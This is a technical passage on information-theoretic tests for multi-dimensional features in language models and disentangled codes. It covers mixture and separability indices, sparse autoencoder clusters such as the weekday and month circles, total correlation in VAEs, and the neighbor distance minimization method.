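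The mixture index depends on the number of dimensions as well as the number of values. If each of n breeds has its own perpendicular direction (a one-hot code), a flat surface passes through all the points but one, so the index is (n − 1)/n, which approaches 1 as n grows. If the n values lie on a circle in a plane, a thin enough band holds only two of them, so the index is 2/n, which approaches 0.

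### How selecting active inputs creates dependence

The choice of inputs can make independent features look dependent. Suppose two on/off features are independent and each is active on 10% of inputs. Over all inputs, their mutual information is 0. Among the inputs where at least one feature is active, 9/19 have only the first, 9/19 have only the second, and 1/19 have both. On these inputs, if the first feature is off, the second must be on. Each feature has an entropy of 0.998 bits and the pair has 1.245 bits, so their mutual information is 0.998 + 0.998 − 1.245 = 0.751 bits.

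Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it for hospital patients in 1946. Two unrelated diseases can appear to exclude each other among patients, because a person with neither disease is less likely to be in hospital.

The effect is stronger for rarer features. If each is active on 1% of inputs, the selected inputs give 0.959 bits. Two features that truly exclude each other give 1 bit, so after selection the two cases look much alike:

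| Two features, each active on 10% of inputs | All inputs | Inputs with at least one active |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 bits | 0.751 bits |
| Mutually exclusive | 0.016 bits | 1 bit |

Measuring a feature only where it is active makes sense for a true two-dimensional feature, whose coordinates switch on together. But Engels and colleagues' search has to start with candidate groups of directions, some of which may be unrelated. It drops an input only when every direction in the group is inactive, which is the selection that raises the mutual information from 0 to 0.751 bits.

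The mixture index corrects for some of this. If the two features have fixed, equal strengths and perpendicular directions, 18 of every 19 selected points lie on one line, so the mixture index is 0.947 and the ranking score is close to zero. If their strengths vary independently, the points spread along two perpendicular lines, with about 47% of them on each. The separability index is then 0.751 bits and the score is about 0.4, twice that of a disc, even though the features are independent over the full set of inputs.

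A researcher can check for the effect by also computing the mutual information over all inputs. The 0.016 bits of a truly exclusive pair is small, but for on/off features, about a thousand independent inputs are enough to distinguish it from zero.

### Clusters of sparse autoencoder directions

Data projected onto most planes in a high-dimensional space looks nearly Gaussian, so a search needs a way to choose promising planes. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates. An autoencoder could represent a circle with two directions, but both would have to be active for nearly every point, and the training penalty discourages this. The penalty is lower if the autoencoder learns many directions around the circle and activates only a few for each point. Neighbouring directions are similar, so grouping by cosine similarity should put them in one cluster.

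The researchers tested this reasoning on artificial data. An autoencoder with ten directions, trained on points from a single circle, spread its directions around the circle and used a subset of them for each point. In a second test, each point in a ten-dimensional space lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 64 directions and used a clustering algorithm to divide the directions into two groups, which matched the two planes exactly. This was an easy case, because the circles were perpendicular and never active together, and the researchers gave the algorithm the correct number of groups.

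For the small version of GPT-2, they used a published autoencoder with about 25,000 directions, trained on layer 7, and divided the directions into 1,000 clusters. They rebuilt the activation vectors from each cluster's directions alone. From plots of about 500 clusters, they picked out three in which the points formed a circle in the right order: the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century.

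To test whether the two indices could have found these clusters automatically, they computed both in planes of neighbouring principal components, averaged each index over the planes, and ranked all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M). As an alternative, they sorted the clusters by each index separately and ranked them by the smaller of each cluster's two positions.

| Cluster | Rank by S × (1 − M) | Rank by smaller position |
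|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 9 | 8 |
| Months of the year | 28 | 105 |
| Years of the 20th century | 15 | 12 |

If the score were unrelated to circular shape, the chance of all three clusters landing in the top 28 would be about 1 in 50,000, so the score does reflect the circular shape the researchers saw. But they chose the clusters by looking at projections onto principal components, and the score measures shape in the same kind of projection, so the ranks do not independently test whether the clusters are meaningful. The months' drop from 28th to 105th also shows how much a ranking can depend on how it combines the two indices.

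Mistral 7B gave a similar result. Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 directions each on three of its layers. That was too many directions for the clustering method they had used on GPT-2, so they linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine below 0.5. In layer 8 this produced about 2,700 clusters with between 2 and 1,000 directions. They inspected about 2,000 by eye and again found circles for the days and the months, but no other clearly irreducible features. On these circles, points for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January.

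The days-of-the-week cluster still appeared after moderate changes to the cosine threshold. If the threshold was too low, all directions merged into one cluster, and if it was too high, each direction formed its own cluster. Changing the number of neighbours had little effect.

The same two circles appear in both models, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one autoencoder. Their appearance in both does not show how common such features are, because the researchers recognised only a few among the thousands of clusters they inspected.

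### What two-dimensional planes miss

Averaging over the four planes can hide a clear result. For example, a noiseless circle scores about 2.4 bits on the grid. If it lies in components 2 and 3, and the other components are independent of it and of one another, the average is only 0.6 bits.

The search also never pairs components 2 and 4. The two axes of an evenly filled circle have equal variance, so they are normally neighbouring components. But if a model uses some parts of a circle much more than others, the two variances differ, and an unrelated component can fall between them, in which case the circle would appear in none of the planes searched.

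Projecting a feature with more than two dimensions onto a plane can sharply lower its separability index. The surface of a sphere in three dimensions has an infinite index, because two coordinates determine the third up to its sign, but its projection onto a plane scores 0.79 bits. The corresponding surface in four dimensions also has an infinite index, but its projection onto any plane is a uniform disc, which scores 0.209 bits. This is below the half-bit threshold, so the search would classify the feature as separable.

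Such features may be common. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) replaces the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with small blocks of directions. The block versions gave shorter total descriptions of a vision model's activations, and the concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions. If language models are similar, planes would accurately show only the simplest of these concepts.

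The two-dimensional test can also make the opposite error and mistake a one-hot code for a circular feature. Suppose a model encodes seven equally common, mutually exclusive values along seven perpendicular directions. In the full space, the separability index is at most 0.592 bits, because one split separates a single value from the other six. The mixture index is 6/7, so the score is at most 0.08, and the test correctly identifies a mixture. But the points have the same variance in every direction in which they vary, so principal component analysis could return any plane within the space they span. In one such plane, the seven points form a regular heptagon, which scores 1.39.

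### The unexplained clusters

Eight clusters scored higher than the days of the week, and only three of the top 28 are the known circles. Engels and colleagues plotted the 11 highest-scoring clusters and coloured the points by the current token and by the next one. Colouring by the current token showed clear patterns in all 11. In two clusters, labelled "such" and "B", colouring by the next token also showed some grouping that the current token did not explain. Engels and colleagues suggest that this might reflect belief states, which are a model's probabilities for the hidden situation that produces the text.

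A simpler explanation for many of the high scores is that the clusters encode which of several tokens is present. Only one of these tokens can be present at a time, and a few tight groups of points in a plane have high mutual information whether or not their arrangement is meaningful. Small-sample bias would further raise the scores of rare clusters. Researchers could test the token explanation by computing both indices in a cluster's full space, and test for small-sample bias by scoring Gaussian samples of matching size.

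Engels and colleagues say they do not know why they found so few interpretable features. They may have failed to understand some high-scoring clusters, most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may be few such features. They also note that their definitions are purely statistical and do not involve intervening on the model. In separate experiments, they intervened on the circles for days and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which changed the models' answers to calendar questions.

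### Later searches and rival tests

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) again clustered the directions of published GPT-2 and Mistral 7B autoencoders. For each cluster of more than three directions, it counted the principal components needed to cover 80% of the variance. The median cluster had 2.18 times as many directions as components in GPT-2 and 1.67 times as many in Mistral 7B. We would expect this if autoencoders spread multi-dimensional features over several directions. But the method groups directions by similarity, so clusters of similar but unrelated directions would also need fewer components than they have directions.

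A cluster search cannot recover a feature that its autoencoder has not represented, so the choice of autoencoder may limit what the search finds. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of autoencoder suits a particular arrangement of concepts. In a standard (ReLU) autoencoder, each direction is active on one side of a flat boundary, so this type works best for concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. TopK autoencoders activate a fixed number of directions for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. In the paper's tests, autoencoders missed concepts whose arrangement did not suit them.

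Similarity between directions may also be the wrong basis for grouping them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an autoencoder can represent a curved shape. It can use a small set of directions that spans the shape and is active at every point, or it can "tile" the shape with many directions that each respond to one region. In practice, they mostly found an inefficient mix of the two. On a tiled circle, the directions for opposite regions point opposite ways and are seldom active together, so grouping by cosine similarity or joint activity would miss that they belong together.

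Bhalla and colleagues therefore group directions with an Ising model, which assigns a coupling to each pair. The coupling is positive if the two directions tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. They treat a strong coupling of either sign as evidence that two directions belong to the same shape. On artificial data made from known shapes in 128 dimensions, the groups matched the true shapes. On a language model, the method recovered shapes already known from labelled data and proposed new ones.

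These results make the mixture test harder to interpret, because two autoencoder directions that never fire together may be separate features or may represent two regions of one circle. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to examine where the points lie in activation space as well as which directions are active.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the clustering step but looks for a different shape, the simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. If the corners stand for mutually exclusive possibilities, a point inside can represent the probability of each. The study clustered 16,384 autoencoder directions from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, fitted a simplex to each cluster, and ran predictive, causal and semantic tests on the best candidates. On a small transformer trained on data from five independent hidden processes, the same method recovered all five,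 with an average R² of 0.61 on held-out data.

The two indices would be a poor substitute for this test. A model's graded belief over three possibilities would form a filled triangle, which has a low mixture index, about 0.15, because its points spread over the whole area. But the triangle's separability index is 0.443 bits, just below the half-bit threshold, so Engels and colleagues' criteria would class the belief as probably separable. If the model were always certain, only the corners would remain, and the criteria would class them as a mixture instead.

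*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) trains a bilinear autoencoder and uses its weights, rather than activation statistics, to find groups of features that interact strongly when the autoencoder reconstructs activations. The groups do not depend on a choice of active inputs, so the search avoids the selection effect. But the researchers inspected about 50 candidates and picked the most interesting, so the examples do not show how often the method finds something meaningful.

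### The disagreement over mutually exclusive features

Engels and colleagues count a one-hot code for "breed of dog" as reducible, treating "beagle" and "poodle" as two separate features that never occur together. They reserve "irreducible" for features that need several dimensions at once, whose points spread over the whole plane or higher-dimensional space. If many points gather on a line within that space, the line is probably a simpler feature.

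Huang and Hahn treat a group of features that never occur together as one variable with its own subspace. For example, the previous token in a text can be "the" or "a" but not both, and the subject of a sentence can be Alice or Bob. An algorithm would store each of these facts in a single variable that takes one value at a time. Huang and Hahn's method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), is meant to divide activation space into such subspaces.

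They also give a reason why training should produce them. A network will confuse features that often occur together unless their directions are perpendicular, but features that never occur together don't interfere, so they can share dimensions with little harm. To test this, they trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features were in two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. After training, directions from different groups were perpendicular, and each group occupied five dimensions. The separation weakened when each group was inactive on 75% of inputs, since features from different groups then rarely occurred together.

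*Toy Models and Tegum Products* (Jermyn, 2022) explains why networks can also form perpendicular subspaces when features are merely sparse, so finding such subspaces does not prove that the features form exclusive groups. In a comment on the post, Neel Nanda gives the example of 1,000 features in 100 dimensions. Putting 500 in the first 50 dimensions and 500 in the rest makes 250,000 pairs exactly perpendicular but increases the overlap within each half. Whether this lowers the training loss depends on how strongly the loss penalizes the worst overlaps compared with the number of overlaps. In Huang and Hahn's experiment, the subspaces did match the groups, so exclusivity had an effect there, but a subspace in a real model could result from either exclusivity or sparsity.

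Huang and Hahn suggest that each of their groups corresponds to one irreducible feature in Engels and colleagues' sense, because its members depend on each other and not on other groups. This argument covers separability but overlooks the mixture condition. In the 40-feature network, every point of a group lies along one of 20 directions, so the group is a mixture by the strict definition. The graded mixture index is more favourable to their suggestion, because in five dimensions a flat surface through the origin normally contains only four of the 20 directions, which gives an index of little more than 0.2. The index would be at least 0.95 if each feature had its own perpendicular direction.

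The two views both group the days of the week together, but for different reasons. Huang and Hahn count the days as one variable because they exclude one another, as dog breeds do, however the model arranges them. Engels and colleagues count them as one feature because the model places them around a circle, and would count seven features if the model gave each day its own perpendicular direction. Mutual exclusivity is a fact about the text, whereas the mixture index measures how the model has used its dimensions. Huang and Hahn's grouping is more useful for listing a model's variables, since it does not change with the encoding. The mixture index is better suited to deciding whether single directions are an adequate description.

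A third position is that single directions are enough. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every representation is a sum of a few one-dimensional "atomic" features from a large dictionary. They prove that, if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes the representations exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. The theory predicts that larger autoencoders keep the most common features of smaller ones. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features from autoencoders with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in autoencoders of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 directions. This suggests that many single directions are stable across autoencoder sizes, but it does not test whether representing the days of the week or the months requires a plane.

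Under these assumptions, any small set of atomic directions must be far from linearly dependent, but any three directions in a plane are dependent. So if several atomic features can be active at once, seven separate features for the days of the week cannot all lie in the plane of the circle. They would have to extend into other dimensions, and the circle would be only a projection of them, like the heptagon that a one-hot code can form when projected onto a plane.

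A researcher could check whether the circle of weekdays is real by averaging the activation vectors for each day and measuring how the seven averages vary. They can vary in at most six dimensions. If the variance is about equal in all six, the days form a one-hot code and the circle is an arbitrary projection of it. If nearly all the variance lies in two dimensions, the circle is real, and seven atomic features cannot account for it.

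## More than two parts: total correlation and scores for learned codes

Mutual information measures the dependence between two groups of coordinates in a representation. Total correlation, which Satosi Watanabe introduced in 1960, extends this to any number of groups. In 2018, researchers began to use it as a training penalty, hoping that independent coordinates would also be meaningful. In later experiments on thousands of networks, independence was a poor predictor of whether the coordinates were meaningful.

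### Total correlation as a sum of mutual informations

For variables Z₁, …, Zₙ, the total correlation is

TC = H(Z₁) + … + H(Zₙ) − H(Z₁, …, Zₙ).

Total correlation is zero exactly when all n variables are independent, and for two variables it equals their mutual information. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, call the name unfortunate because the quantity measures dependence in general, not only correlation.

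By the chain rule, the joint entropy is H(Z₁) + H(Z₂ | Z₁) + H(Z₃ | Z₁, Z₂) + …, where H(Z₂ | Z₁) is the uncertainty that remains about Z₂ once we know Z₁. Subtracting this from the separate entropies term by term gives

TC = I(Z₁; Z₂) + I(Z₁, Z₂; Z₃) + … + I(Z₁, …, Zₙ₋₁; Zₙ).

Each term measures how much one more variable depends on all those before it. Changing the order changes the terms but not their sum.

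The variables can also be groups of coordinates. The total correlation of all the coordinates equals the total correlation between the groups plus the total correlation inside each group. The two coordinates of a circle depend on each other and belong in the same group, so a search for independent subspaces, such as NDM, should reduce only the total correlation between groups.

### Three bits that are independent in pairs

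Let X and Y be independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and let Z be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Any two of the three bits are independent. If X is 0, for example, Z equals Y and is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But any two of the bits determine the third.

The binary variables X, Y and Z each have an entropy of 1 bit. Together they take only four combinations, all equally likely, so their joint entropy is 2 bits and their total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. In the chain-rule sum, I(X; Y) is 0 bits and I(X, Y; Z) is 1 bit.

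Dual total correlation, which Te Sun Han defined in 1978, is another extension of mutual information:

DTC = H(Z₁, …, Zₙ) − Σ H(Zᵢ | all the others).

Each subtracted term is the uncertainty that remains about one variable when all the others are known. In the exclusive-or example these terms are all zero, so the dual total correlation is 2 bits. The table compares this case with two others.

| Three fair bits | Mutual information of each pair | TC | DTC |
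|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third is the exclusive-or of the others | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three copies of one bit | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Total correlation and dual total correlation are both zero only when all the variables are independent, but comparing them shows what kind of dependence is present. Total correlation is larger when the variables repeat the same information, and dual total correlation is larger when the information appears only in combinations of variables.

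Low pairwise values, such as most of those that GMM-MI gave for a six-number code, therefore do not show that all the parts of a code are jointly independent. The covariance matrix does not reveal the exclusive-or dependence either, because the three bits are uncorrelated. For a Gaussian, the total correlation is half the logarithm of the ratio of the product of the variances to the determinant of the covariance matrix S, and this formula gives zero for the three bits.

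### Total correlation inside a variational autoencoder

Researchers call a code disentangled if each of its coordinates changes with only one factor of variation, such as an object's size or position. Most attempts to learn such codes without labels have modified the variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an input x into a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over codes, with a separate mean and variance for each coordinate, and its decoder reconstructs x from a code z drawn from that distribution. Training penalizes the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of q(z|x) from a standard Gaussian p(z).

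Chen and colleagues split this penalty into three parts. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and q(zⱼ) the distribution of coordinate j. Then

q(z|x)/p(z) = [q(z|x)/q(z)] × [q(z)/∏ q(zⱼ)] × [∏ q(zⱼ)/∏ p(zⱼ)].

Taking logarithms and averaging gives

penalty = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The three terms measure the information the code carries about the input, the dependence between its coordinates, and how far each coordinate's distribution is from a standard Gaussian.

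Suppose a two-number code is Gaussian, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.1 to each number. The code carries 2.585 bits about the input and has a total correlation of 0.737 bits. Each number has a standard Gaussian distribution, so the third term is zero and the penalty is the sum of the other two, 3.322 bits.

The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues published in 2017, multiplies the whole penalty by a number β greater than 1. With β = 4, the example's penalty rises to 13.3 bits, most of it from the term that penalizes carrying information. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, object that this encourages the network to discard information and so worsens its reconstructions. In their β-TCVAE, Chen and colleagues multiply only the total correlation, which gives a penalty of 5.5 bits here. They also tried removing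 the information term, but this made no significant difference.

The total correlation is hard to compute during training because q(z) averages the encoder's distributions for every input in the dataset. The distributions for other inputs usually give a code almost no density, so averaging over a small random batch underestimates q(z). Chen and colleagues always include the input that produced the code in the average and reweight the others. The estimate is still biased, but it requires no extra network.

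### Estimating it with classifiers

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds a penalty on total correlation to the ordinary objective and estimates it with a classifier. The procedure resembles MINE:

1. Draw a batch of codes from the encoder.
2. Draw another batch and shuffle each coordinate separately across it to remove the dependence between coordinates.
3. Train the classifier to output D(z), the probability that a code z is real and not shuffled.
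4. Average log [D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over the real codes.

For the exclusive-or bits, the real codes have four combinations with probability 1/4 each, and the shuffled codes have eight with probability 1/8 each. A perfect classifier gives every real combination D = 2/3, so each contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is the correct total correlation. An imperfect classifier usually underestimates it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) reject this estimate for their measurements in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* because it is consistently too low. Researchers still use it in training, however. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) applies it to discrete codes, in which each coordinate takes one of K values.

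In *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation*, Yeats, Liu and Li (2023) suspect that such methods are unreliable because they must model the joint density. They trained a classifier to tell Gaussian samples from uniform noise and calculated the Gaussian density from its output. This worked in up to about eight dimensions, but in higher dimensions hardly any noise points fell near the Gaussian samples, and the estimate failed. Estimating the density of one coordinate given all the others did not have this problem.

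They therefore minimize dual total correlation. Its formula seems to require the joint entropy too, but it can also be written, for any chosen coordinate i, as

DTC = H(all except Zᵢ) − Σ H(Zⱼ | all others), summed over j ≠ i.

Adjusting only Zᵢ leaves the first term unchanged, so training needs only the conditional entropies. They measure progress with TC + DTC, which equals the mutual information between each coordinate and the rest, summed over all coordinates. Their network, the Gaussian Channel Autoencoder, adds noise to the code, which keeps these quantities finite. It also trains one small classifier per coordinate.

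When they doubled the code from 10 to 20 coordinates, their network's disentanglement scores hardly changed, while FactorVAE's fell on every measure. FactorVAE's scores mostly recovered with a stronger penalty, so part of the difference may come from the settings. Training the new method's many classifiers also takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to the learning rate.

### Comparing coordinates with known factors

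Total correlation measures dependence among the coordinates of a code, so it needs no labels, but it cannot show whether a coordinate follows a particular property of the input. Kim and Mnih call low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement, because a code of pure noise has independent coordinates but carries no information about the input.

Chen and colleagues' mutual information gap (MIG) scores a code against known factors. For each factor, it takes the highest mutual information with any single coordinate of the code, subtracts the second-highest, and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over the factors. It reaches 1 if each factor has one coordinate that determines it and the other coordinates carry no information about it.

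The difference between the two kinds of score appears even with two independent fair bits, v₁ and v₂, as the factors:

| Code | TC (bits) | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂ | 0 | 1 |
| v₁, exclusive-or of v₁ and v₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| v₁, v₂, v₁, v₂ | 2 | 0 |

Total correlation cannot distinguish the first three codes. The second code contains all the information about both factors, but neither coordinate alone contains any information about v₂. The last code gets a gap of 0 only because it stores everything twice, which Chen and colleagues deliberately penalize. Whitened Gaussian codes are similarly ambiguous because their coordinates stay independent under every rotation while the gap changes.

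Scores that use labels can also fail. An earlier test held one factor fixed, varied the others, and used a linear classifier to identify the fixed factor from the codes. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100% accuracy although its codes did not capture the orientation of the shapes. The classifier could identify orientation as the fixed factor by elimination when all the other factors varied.

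Chen and colleagues reported that lower total correlation was associated with a higher mutual information gap. They trained β-TCVAEs with different values of β on images of simple shapes and of synthetic faces, and averaged both scores over 40 random starts for each value. The averages had a strong negative correlation, which was weaker for β-VAEs.

### The study of 12,600 networks

Locatello and colleagues tested these methods on a much larger scale. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, at six penalty strengths, with 50 random starts each, on seven image datasets. That makes 12,600 networks, all with ten-number codes. They scored the networks with six measures of disentanglement, including the mutual information gap.

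Stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of the sampled codes, as intended. But researchers normally use the encoder's mean, without the noise, as the representation. The total correlation of the means generally rose, except with a method that directly penalizes correlation between them.

Noise can produce this difference. In the earlier example, the sampled numbers have a correlation of 0.8 and a total correlation of 0.737 bits. Their means have a variance of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.89, which gives a total correlation of 1.13 bits. The effect is much larger for coordinates that the network barely uses. If two means have variance 0.01 and a correlation of 0.99, and noise brings each sampled coordinate's variance up to 1, the total correlation is 2.8 bits for the means and below 0.0001 bits for the samples. Stronger penalties may well leave more coordinates barely used.

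Total correlation also predicted disentanglement poorly. Locatello and colleagues compared it and other label-free scores, such as reconstruction error, with the six disentanglement measures. They found some correlations but no consistent pattern, and concluded that nobody could reliably use these scores to identify well-disentangled networks. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest.

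Using labels from another dataset to choose a method and penalty strength helped little. A choice made on one dataset with one measure matched or beat a random choice in 54.9% of trials when applied to a different dataset and measure, compared with 80.7% when only the random start changed. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed to learn the factors from the code.

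These results are more compatible with Chen and colleagues' than they seem. An average over 40 starts can follow the total correlation closely while single runs scatter widely around it, and a researcher has to choose a single run. Locatello and colleagues also calculated total correlation with the Gaussian formula, which they acknowledge can give a low value even when the parts are dependent, so a better estimate might have been more informative.

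Yeats and colleagues later provided some evidence for this. Across their networks, the logarithm of TC + DTC had a correlation of −0.823 with the mutual information gap, and they call the sum a promising label-free indicator. However, their figure pools two datasets and different noise levels. Networks trained without a penalty also had very low gaps, so the correlation may partly reflect the difference between penalized and unpenalized networks. It does not show that the sum can identify the best of several penalized networks.

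*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the large study, adds that measures of disentanglement sometimes disagree about which codes are disentangled and differ systematically in their estimates.

### Why independence cannot identify the factors

Locatello and colleagues also proved that no method can recover arbitrary independent factors from unlabelled data alone. Their proof constructs a second set of factors that explains the data equally well:

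1. Replace each factor's values by the Gaussian quantiles for their ranks, so that the factors form an isotropic Gaussian.
2. Rotate the Gaussian so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. The coordinates remain independent.
3. Undo the first step, which restores the original distributions.

The new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones and a total correlation of zero, but changing one old factor changes all the new ones. A decoder that first converts the new factors back to the old ones produces exactly the same images, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to tell which set generated them.

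This is consistent with the uniqueness theorems of independent component analysis, which assume linear mixing. A linear map cannot turn a uniform square into a Gaussian cloud and back, so the square still has preferred axes. The theorem does not rule out success in practice, because a network's design may favour one set of factors over another. Locatello and colleagues conclude that researchers should state such assumptions openly.

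### Factors that are correlated in the data

Everything so far assumes that the true factors are independent. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, point out that real factors often are not. Tall people tend to have long feet, but we can imagine changing one without the other. A network trained to produce independent coordinates might instead learn one for overall size and another for foot length relative to height.

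They prove that the usual training objective favours such mixing. A variational autoencoder generates data from codes with independent coordinates. If each coordinate stood for one factor, the factors in the generated data would also be independent, whereas those in the real data are correlated. The model can therefore match the data perfectly only if its code mixes the factors.

To measure the effect, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 networks, most of them without labels, on image datasets in which they correlated one pair of factors. In one dataset, larger objects tended to appear from certain viewing angles. They scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors using the code, with higher scores meaning more mixing. At the strongest correlation, size and angle scored 0.38, while the median for the uncorrelated pairs was 0.09. Without the added correlation, size and angle scored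 0.08. The effect was much smaller on two other datasets, at 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16.

In the networks inspected, one coordinate often followed the main direction of the correlation and another followed the perpendicular direction, much as in principal component analysis. The networks still contained the information about the separate factors. One such network could reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data.

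A little supervision removed much of the mixing. With 100 labelled images, less than 0.02% of the dataset, a linear regression on the two mixed coordinates reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor worked better and often gave a perfect disentanglement score, even with strong correlations.

Chen and colleagues had been more optimistic. In a small test on synthetic faces with dependent poses, they found that β-TCVAE could still find the correct factors, though less often than with independent poses. But the dependence was fairly weak, since the most likely pose was only four times as likely as the least likely one. Träuble and colleagues also found that networks could separate weakly correlated factors.

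*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) notes that two independent subspaces cannot fully encode two correlated factors, so even a fully supervised network loses accuracy if training minimizes the mutual information between the subspaces. The paper proposes conditional independence instead, which requires the subspaces to be independent only among inputs that share the value of a factor.

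### A factorised range of values

In 2021, Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan suggested the weaker requirement that every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others, however rarely. The set of possible values, called the support, is then the product of the separate ranges. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) develops this requirement into a training method.

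Suppose two factors, x and y, each range from 0 to 1, and their joint density is proportional to exp(−(x − y)²/0.08). This is a continuous version of Träuble and colleagues' strongest correlation. Every combination is possible, but most points lie near the line x = y. A code can store the two factors directly, or it can rotate the axes by 45 degrees and store their scaled sum and difference.

| Code | Total correlation | Possible values | Largest gap in the range |
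|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.62 bits | The full square | 0 |
| Scaled sum and difference | 0.14 bits | Half of the square formed by the two ranges | 0.5 |

Total correlation is lower for the sum and difference than for the correct code, so penalising it selects a code that mixes the factors. Comparing the ranges of values selects the correct code, because many combinations of sum and difference cannot occur. For example, when the sum is at its maximum, both factors must be 1, so the difference must be 0. The last column gives the Hausdorff distance, which here is the greatest distance from any point in the product of the two ranges to the nearest possible code.

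The method penalizes this distance for pairs of coordinates. It matched traditional disentanglement methods, and adding it to them raised their scores by more than 60% in relative terms across many kinds of correlation. Networks with better scores also performed better on data unlike their training data.

The support is difficult to measure from a sample, however, because it depends on the rarest points. In the example, only about one point in 85,000 has factors more than 0.8 apart. A sample of 10,000 would probably contain none, so the correct code would also appear to have gaps. Conversely, Gaussian noise makes every combination possible, so the support of a noisy code depends on where the researcher cuts off its tails. A test of pairs also fails to detect the dependence among the exclusive-or bits, because each pair takes all four combinations even though the three bits together take only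 four of the possible eight.

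## Dividing a language model's activation space into nearly independent subspaces

Methods such as FactorVAE train a network to produce independent coordinates. A researcher who wants to interpret an existing language model cannot retrain it in this way, but can choose how to divide its activation vectors. Huang and Hahn presented neighbor distance minimization (NDM) for this purpose at ICLR 2026. NDM learns a division from the activation vectors, without labels or a prior guess about what the model computes. Ideally, each block of dimensions holds one variable, such as the current token or its position in the text.

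### How NDM works

A division consists of a rotation R and a list of block sizes that add up to the dimension of the space. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, Huang and Hahn start with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions. With the settings of their best run, the procedure is:

1. Multiply a batch of 128 activation vectors by R and cut each result into blocks.
2. Within each block, find every vector's nearest neighbour among about 410,000 activations. A vector can have a different neighbour in each block.
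3. Average the distances to these neighbours, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the average.
4. After 20,000 steps, and at intervals of 8,000 steps from then on, estimate the mutual information between every two blocks with KSG, the nearest-neighbour estimator. Divide each estimate by the sum of the two blocks' dimensions.
5. Merge the pairs with the highest results, provided they exceed 0.04. Each round allows at most one merge per eight blocks, and no block can take part in two.
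6. Continue training with the merged blocks, and stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

A rotation preserves the distance between any two points in the full space, so R cannot reduce the loss by shrinking all distances. It can only change how the differences between points are divided among the blocks.

Suppose a three-dimensional space holds two groups of mutually exclusive features. One group has three directions in the horizontal plane, the other has two along the vertical axis, and each point is the sum of one feature from each group. In the horizontal plane, the points lie on three lines, so each has close neighbours. If a subspace instead combines the vertical axis with one horizontal axis, the points spread over a whole plane and lie further apart. For example, 10,000 points placed at random along a line of length 1 are on average 0.00005 from their nearest neighbours, compared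 with 0.005 in a square with sides of length 1.

### From neighbour distances to total correlation

The method does not depend on mutual exclusivity. Huang and Hahn also give what they call a heuristic interpretation, in which NDM reduces the total correlation between the blocks. Rotation leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so any rotation that lowers the sum of the block entropies lowers the total correlation by the same amount.

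Neighbour distances can stand in for the block entropies. Suppose a block has d dimensions and the density near some point is p. A ball of radius r around the point has volume c·rᵈ, where c depends only on d, and it contains about N·p·c·rᵈ of the N points. The nearest neighbour lies roughly where this number reaches 1, which gives −log p ≈ d log r + log(Nc). Entropy is the average of −log p, so

H(block) ≈ d × (average of log r) + constant.

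Kozachenko and Leonenko's entropy estimator has this form. Huang and Hahn's version omits the factor d. Their training loss also omits the logarithm, so it averages the distances r over the points and blocks.

Dropping the logarithm probably changes little within one block, because in many dimensions most points are about equally far from their nearest neighbours, and the logarithm is almost a straight line over such a narrow range. When blocks differ in scale, dropping it can change which division has the lowest loss. For example, four coordinates might hold two independent features, one evenly filling a disc of radius 10 and the other a disc of radius 1. The table compares two ways of dividing this space into planes, with approximate distances for 10,000 points.

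| Division | Total correlation | Sum of average neighbour distances |
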